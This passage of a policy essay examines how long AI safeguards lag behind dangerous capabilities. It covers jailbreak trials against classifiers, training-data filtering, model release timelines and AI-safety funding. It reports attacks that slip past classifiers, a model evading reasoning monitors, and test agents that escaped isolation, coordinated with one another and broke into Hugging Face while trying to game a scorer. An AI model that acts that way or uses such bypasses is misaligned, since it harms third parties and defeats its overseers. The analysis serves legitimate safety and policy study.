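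This prototype was unusable because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic wrote a longer list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account, reports that the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent in automated tests with 10,000 attack prompts. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7 per cent.

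The version that people had attacked for two months was too strict to use, and the usable version had faced only automated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened the usable version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight until the last two days, when four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question had spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the test.

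In some ways the public had an easier task than a real attacker. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated the persistent users and fixed the weakness.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the next version in January 2026. It reported that attackers could get past the old pair of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, and either text could seem harmless by itself. The new "exchange classifier" judges the answer together with the request. It worked better but took 50 per cent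 more computing power to run.

To cut the cost, the researchers put a very cheap check in front of it. As a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

Training sets the probe's weights so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that one alarming word wouldn't be enough to block a harmless answer. A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it needs roughly one twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic of even a small separate classifier.

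In the final system the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the exchange classifier. For those exchanges,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. A suspicious score from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users.

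The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious failures found | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
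| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower running cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with almost 24 per cent for the original. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent of traffic, when Cunningham and colleagues retested the old design alongside the new one. The announcement claims a drop of 87 per cent because it compares the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025.

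The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. At the old pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious failures. If failures occur independently, the chance of finding no more than one is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) = 12 per cent.

A system no better than the old one could have produced the same result about one time in eight. The design gives good reasons to expect an improvement, but one failure is not enough data to measure it.

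### What a fixed number of attackers cannot show

The main limit of a test with a fixed budget is that it shows how much effort failed to break a safeguard, but little about whether another thousand hours would break it. If the public trial of 2025 had closed after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had broken the system. A test also can't represent everyone who might attack. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with two exchange classifiers, but that experts working outside the prize programme found one with great effort and automated tools.

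Classifiers already in use have since failed in the same way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced automated attack got at least 92 per cent of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Claude models, with little loss in answer quality. This result doesn't invalidate the earlier measurements, because few people can mount such an attack. But one skilled group can pass its method to many unskilled ones, and a count of failures per 100,000 attempts doesn't reflect that.

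The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards is more informative than whether anyone succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding one is taking longer for some models. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported a roughly fortyfold increase, from minutes to several hours. Several hours won't stop a determined group, but they may deter a casual user and give the company more time to notice.

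Grading adds its own errors, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human judgements and found that it missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes. If p is the true success rate, such a grader reports

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

The grader makes a weak safeguard look better than it is and a strong one look worse. It reports a success rate of 39 per cent when half of all attacks succeed, and nearly 4 per cent when only 2 per cent do.

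An average can also hide a gap, because a classifier that stops 95 per cent of attacks may stop every familiar kind but none of one unusual kind, which attackers will then use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the detection rate separately for each family of attacks, at a threshold that keeps false positives low enough for ordinary users to accept. Anthropic's prototype had a 44 per cent refusal rate, which is too high to meet that standard, so its good results are not evidence about a usable product.

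### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

People who download an open-weight model can run it without its classifier and train away its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make a model safer to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training.

Their filter has two stages, like Anthropic's classifiers, so that a check that needs little computing can handle most of the material. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms, and more than 90 per cent contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

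The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total, including a good deal of harmless biology.

For safety, the researchers measured knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, using a public set of multiple-choice questions. A model could score 46 per cent on this set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together and so couldn't compare them.

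In that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice they did worse than an unfiltered model, as intended, but not quite as badly as models given "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not clearly fall. These were small models that couldn't compete with others of their size, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same filter would weaken a leading model's general abilities.

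### Retraining, and supplying the missing text

The filtered models were unusually resistant when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They still had little of it after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, where each step is one small adjustment of the parameters. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking was much easier to undo than filtering. Even retraining the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles removed it, so somebody adapting a model for an innocent purpose could remove it by accident.

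The likely reason is that training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place and only discourages its use. An attacker then has to undo only a small amount of training, but would have to teach the subject from the beginning to a model that lacked the knowledge.

Ten thousand steps are still not many. The longest attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. Anyone who can pay that can afford a longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is obtaining the text an attack needs. The documents and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how large that obstacle is, and it will shrink if other AI models can write the missing text.

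Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had kept them from learning the facts but had not impaired their reading comprehension. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

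This weakness is less serious when the text is easy to find, since a person who has the document can read it without a model. It matters more for a capable model that could connect many scattered papers and explain them to a novice, an ability that multiple-choice questions don't test. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from the weakness by filtering the model for everyone and giving approved scientists access to a database of the missing material.

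Other research suggests that filtering removes facts better than it changes behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which models trained on filtered data also resisted relearning. But two other groups found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, while rudeness or a willingness to obey can emerge from almost any text. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data for dangerous content, but when *Deep Ignorance* came out, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

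### When each safeguard can be ready

Data filtering is the only one of these safeguards that can be in place before the dangerous capability exists, because the developer chooses the filter before training starts. Filtering took about a day and a half in *Deep Ignorance*, so it need not delay a release. But the developer has to know in advance what to remove. If someone discovers a new danger after training, the developer must train again or use another safeguard.

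Developers usually finish classifiers between training and release. They can start earlier, because the training examples come from written rules and a classifier built on one model can guard another. A probe requires the finished model because it uses that model's activations, and realistic tests by attackers require the finished model too. Refining what a classifier blocks also takes time. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that blocked nearly all biology, then spent several weeks in 2026 rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. A developer in a hurry can therefore release a crude classifier on time and refine it later, but early users will have more harmless requests blocked.

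The repair to DNA screening came only after researchers had found the failure, but no one had to be harmed, or even attempt an attack, first. Anyone with the design programs and access to the screening software could have run the test when the programs first appeared, and the programs' makers could have run it before release.

| Safeguard | Earliest it can be ready | How to repair it after a failure | Works on downloaded copies? |
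|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Before training | Train a new model | Yes, until somebody retrains the model or supplies the text |
| Classifier | Between training and release | Change the rules and retrain the classifier, in weeks | No |
| Updated DNA screening | After a test finds the gap | Update the software at each company | Yes, if the DNA company screens the order |

DNA screening works in the last case because it doesn't depend on the AI model. Anyone who runs the design program still needs somebody to make the DNA, however they have altered the program. The makers of a protein-design program can't rely entirely on screening, because it has been largely voluntary for American companies for decades.

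## What the release record of AI models shows about the lag

Controlled tests measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, but not how long people wait for one. The best evidence of the wait is the record of when AI companies announced a dangerous capability, released it and added a safeguard. In the best-documented cases, all from 2026, the wait lasted weeks or months, whereas railway workers waited decades for the automatic coupler. AI companies had the advantage of being able to update every customer's model at once.

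### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said it was withholding the model from general release because the improvement was so large. It offered access only to selected organisations that would use the model to defend important software. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

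*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic's statement that general release would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a new model from its less dangerous Opus series. Its engineers could learn from real use while mistakes would still do fairly little harm, as Wildavsky recommended. Willison thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

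On 9 June Anthropic launched the next version of the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Mythos 5 has the same parameters but fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

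Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on this problem in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Part of the delay was therefore probably due to staffing, which a company can change, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much sooner a larger team would have finished.

The evidence that the safeguards were ready was fairly good but limited. Outside testers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the 2025 public trial had shown that one can turn up in the last days of a test, and the UK's AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in brief testing. Anthropic said that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale.

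The invention lag was 63 days if it began with the April announcement. Exposure was low during that time because few organisations had the model. The adoption lag for the public version was zero, because everyone who used Fable 5 also used its classifiers.

However, holding back Mythos Preview did not keep its abilities rare for long. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to the Korean technology site Digital Today. If a company delays a release until a safeguard is ready, it limits access to the model's abilities only until its rivals catch up, unless they also delay their releases.

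### The export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

| From | To | Days |
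|---|---|---|
| Early version in use inside Anthropic, 24 February | Preview for selected organisations, 7 April | 42 |
| Preview for selected organisations, 7 April | Fable 5 on general release, 9 June | 63 |
| Fable 5 on general release, 9 June | Export controls and withdrawal, 12 June | 3 |
| Withdrawal, 12 June | Mythos 5 back for approved US organisations, 26 June | 14 |
| Withdrawal, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 |
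| Withdrawal, 12 June | Fable 5 back on general release, 1 July | 19 |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approved organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

That figure describes one known technique, not the safeguards as a whole. A persistent attacker could also still get through. If one try in a hundred succeeded and each try were independent, 69 tries would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says, however, that any answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

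### Whether the withdrawal was justified

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company says the Amazon researchers got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon.

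Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the administration feared hostile users would get past the safeguards, and that the Amazon report had convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were close. This concern is a better argument than the bypass itself, because a harmless failure can reveal a weakness that someone will later exploit to do harm. Officials also had to decide before anyone had finished checking what weaker models could do.

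But export controls were a poor fit for the problem, because a bypass works regardless of the user's nationality and restricting foreign access does not repair a classifier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a complete withdrawal.

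Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the office that had stopped Fable 5 was allowing companies to sell advanced AI chips to China. Some security professionals complained that Fable 5's filters already blocked much of their routine defensive work. The withdrawal cut off their access entirely, and the fix that ended the withdrawal made the filters stricter.

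On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this bypass. If people could get the same help from models that stayed on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days prevented little harm. The episode showed that a company can train and install a repair within three weeks, but part of that time went on negotiations, so the engineering may have taken less time.

### What the filters cost users

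At launch, Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The share of sessions with false positives was presumably lower, since some of the flagged requests would have been dangerous. The 5 per cent figure is still far above the 0.05 per cent of traffic that Anthropic's best experimental system had refused in tests published that January. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and the new classifiers had a much wider scope. An answer from Opus 4.8 is also more useful to the user than a refusal.

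The filters affected some users far more than others. A novelist might never notice them, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model until Anthropic refined its rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The classifier that Anthropic added in June flagged still more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged these false alarms but gave no figure for them.

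Anthropic accepted these errors because, it wrote, its priority was to launch Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The 63 days are therefore the time it took to build a crude safeguard. The main risk of releasing a model early with overly broad safeguards is that the company has little reason to narrow them once most customers are satisfied.

A fourth filter caused more anger, although it affected far fewer requests. It covered work on building frontier language models, because Anthropic worried about helping other developers create dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The original system card, the safety report published at launch, disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with such work without telling the user. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

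Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the restriction was backwards. If Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, he wrote, the leading laboratory should stop using its best model for that research and give everybody else access to it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic apologised within about a day and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to the older model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June.

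Secrecy has one advantage, since an attacker who sees a refusal knows that the attempt has failed. But a user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. Users also cannot report a false positive that looks like an ordinary mistake, so the company loses complaints that would help it make the filter more precise, and outsiders cannot count those errors either.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

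OpenAI took less than half as long to release a model with a similar hazard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for a coming model called Astra. A model gets that rating if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

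OpenAI delayed some of GPT-6 Astra's development and tightened security around the rest. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, but wider access for defenders was planned.

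The shorter interval doesn't prove that OpenAI worked faster. OpenAI had been adding to its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, so it had less left to build. It also chose when to announce the hazard, and the interval would be longer than 27 days if counted from when the model first showed such abilities.

In OpenAI's tests with known and new jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers add another layer of protection, but OpenAI expected them to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits on access would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

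A safeguard that worked on last year's model can become less reliable as models improve, and may need to be reinvented. One example is OpenAI's use of other programs to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to.

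OpenAI also described Astra as its best-aligned model, meaning the one most likely to stay within the limits its users set. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two findings come from different tests and could both be right, but customers were already using the model when AISI published its finding.

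### What AISI found with the safeguards off

In mid-November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a Critical rating. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported both models' results on the institute's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders had followed many of the best practices in cyber defence and had not planted a way in.

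| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

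AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measures the hazard the safeguards must contain, not how well they contain it. Without the safeguards, both models were much more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second Astra model needed less than 40 per cent of the first one's time and money, though they launched less than three months apart. If a method for defeating the safeguards spread, attacks using it would be cheap.

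Another outside test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, found clearer limits. It set the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

AISI's range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. OpenAI had warned of the hazard earlier, in its own rating of GPT-6 Astra, but a government that relied only on AISI's test would not have learned how dangerous the model was until 89 days after its release.

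### How soon open-weight models catch up

A classifier on a company's own computers delays misuse only until people can download an equally capable model without one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that delay by matching each leading open-weight model to the earlier closed model it most resembled.

The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks for the longer comparison.

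The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around these refusals. Price was not an obstacle either, since a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also made less progress.

Let G be the time from a closed model's announcement until an open-weight model matches it, and L the time until the closed model goes on general release with a working safeguard. The longest period for which the safeguard can keep that level of capability away from attackers while the public uses the model is

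protected use = G − L.

For the Mythos class, the lag L was about two months. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's cyber abilities four to seven months after it, Fable 5's classifiers would have been in use for two to five months before those abilities were available without them. If the classifiers had taken seven months to build, the open-weight model would have arrived by the time they were ready. Keeping the model private until the open-weight model arrived would have protected people for just as long, but nobody outside the selected organisations would have benefited from it.

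If the gap holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release. These dates are rough, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

G − L also applies to only one level of capability, so it doesn't limit the usefulness of safeguards in general. When open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview, the classifiers on newer and stronger models will still withhold capabilities that attackers can't download. Defenders can use the interval to find and repair flaws, so a capability may do less damage once it is freely available. That depends on how many defenders have access to the guarded models during the interval.

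### The break-in at Hugging Face

Exposure can begin before a model is released, although all these intervals are counted from release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and data. An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a programming environment. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

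OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it switched off the safeguards that protect its public products so that it could find the upper limit of the models' ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions and then attacked outside systems to try to gain an advantage on the test.

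About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show how long the warning signs lasted:

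| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board after OpenAI has unknowingly wiped it |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
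| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after the first message and three days after the victim had gone public. OpenAI recognized the problem late because the team that saw the early signs in May had not made their importance clear to the people who handled a related failure in early July.

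By the definition used for other technologies, this was an accident, because no person intended the harm. But it looked like a deliberate attack to Hugging Face, and the agents searched for ways around each barrier as a human intruder would. The usual assumption that accidental hazards don't adapt to safeguards is therefore wrong for systems like these.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the safeguards had already been invented, and the remaining lag was in adopting them inside the company. But leaving them on during the test would have hidden the abilities OpenAI wanted to measure. A test that removes one safeguard needs another around it, such as stronger isolation and constant monitoring. AISI has since reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in its own cyber testing, so the difficulty is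 not unique to OpenAI.

Those replacements take time and computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A competitor that skipped monitoring could run about a fifth more work on the same machines.

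The break-in also strengthened complaints about uneven access to the best models. Hugging Face's staff contained the attack and began reconstructing it with open-source models, while the agents attacking them ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models. Willison called it the strongest case yet that this imbalance makes software harder to secure. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its access scheme for defenders. Wider access would have helped Hugging Face sooner, but each additional organisation with an unfiltered model is another place from which the model could be misused or stolen.

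### How far the dates can be trusted

The companies decided which events to announce and when, and the choice of dates can double the measured lag. For the Mythos class, the lag is 63 days from the April announcement to Fable 5's launch, but 105 days from the first internal use on 24 February. If the safeguard counts as working only from 1 July, when the government had accepted it, the lag is 127 days. The dangerous abilities must have emerged even earlier, during training, because 24 February is the date Anthropic approved the model for its staff.

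Independent checks help less than they might. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, and these excluded the earliest messages and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

The record also contains very few cases, all from two companies that test for dangerous abilities and publish the results. If a developer never tests its model, there is no date on which it recognised the hazard, so its lag is missing from the record. An average of the recorded lags would probably be too short, just as a history of successful safeguards makes the lag look shorter by leaving out hazards that still have none.

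Models that companies don't release are even harder to count. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's research prototype because its agents attacked somebody else's computers. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard of the prototype.

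## Current policies meant to bring AI safeguards forward

A policy can shorten the lag by getting a safeguard invented sooner or used by more developers. It can also reduce exposure during the lag by holding back a dangerous model or giving defenders a head start. According to *Risk-sensitive innovation*, such policies need people who can foresee what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival, which is sometimes possible. AI has already advanced faster than some designers of today's policies expected.

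### Public money for research

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing power and advice from AISI's staff. Canadian and Australian public bodies supported the fund, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

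No company has to use what the project's researchers find. AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it planned other academic grants. It is too early to know whether the first round will lead to a working safeguard.

The most obvious criticism is that the sums are tiny. When the UK government announced the project, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. But most of that money will not go on research, and a useful method can be cheap and easy to copy, like the data filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

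The government also hopes alignment research will speed up the adoption of AI by making people trust it more. That may be good for the economy, but people may also give more dangerous work to an AI system they trust, just as better brakes led railways to run longer and faster trains.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million for work from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It set out to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control things like power grids. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome. The AI system would have to supply a proof that its plan met the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which can be extremely hard, so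 nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

General-purpose AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency therefore moved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, from adapting AI models to building proof tools. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had also become less likely. A further reason, according to *Safeguarded AI*, was that the most dangerous models might become openly available after all. The agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

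This shifted the programme's work from a safety technology to mainly a defensive one. A gatekeeper would have restricted the AI system, whereas software with proven security protects a hospital whichever model an attacker uses. In May 2026 ARIA offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build such software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). Paying for attackers from the start is sensible, since Sandia found weaknesses in its weapon locks only when its own engineers tried to break them.

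A proof covers only what the specification describes, so an attacker may get in by a route that nobody thought to include. Ammann accepts this, and ARIA is paying for tools that help people review specifications and assumptions. The method suits software better than biology because an engineer can state exactly which parts of a computer's memory a program may use, but nobody can list every answer that would help someone make a weapon.

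### Prizes and purchase commitments

A grant pays for an attempt, while a prize pays only for success. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, a firm that cares only about the expected profit will try when

p × prize > C.

If an attempt costs £10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success, the prize must exceed £50 million for a firm to expect a profit. Five grants of £10 million would cost about the same and produce one success on average. With a prize, the government doesn't have to guess which team will succeed and pays nothing if they all fail, but only firms that can afford to lose £10 million will take part.

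A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist or that nobody yet makes in quantity. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already in late development, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to get a vaccine invented. A government could similarly promise to buy AI services only from companies whose safeguards pass a demanding test. The Alignment Project offers a weaker incentive by giving start-ups access to venture capital.

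It is hard to decide when someone has earned a prize for an AI safeguard. A classifier can withstand days of attack and then fail, as Anthropic's did in a 2025 public trial, so judges need tests that are updated as attacks improve.

Anthropic may have made such a test cheaper. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with its reward programme for attacks on its biology classifiers. Anthropic judged its own success, but an independent institute could run a similar system against every prize entry.

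### Company rules on release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies. Generally, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards when a model gets close to having it. None of the twelve is Chinese, so the list omits the makers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the open-weight models in AISI's comparison.

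The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its subsidiary Google DeepMind.

| Company | After a model crosses a threshold | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps named protections for known chemical and biological weapons, and follows a list of security and monitoring plans for AI that speeds up research | Does not promise to meet its own standard for the industry |
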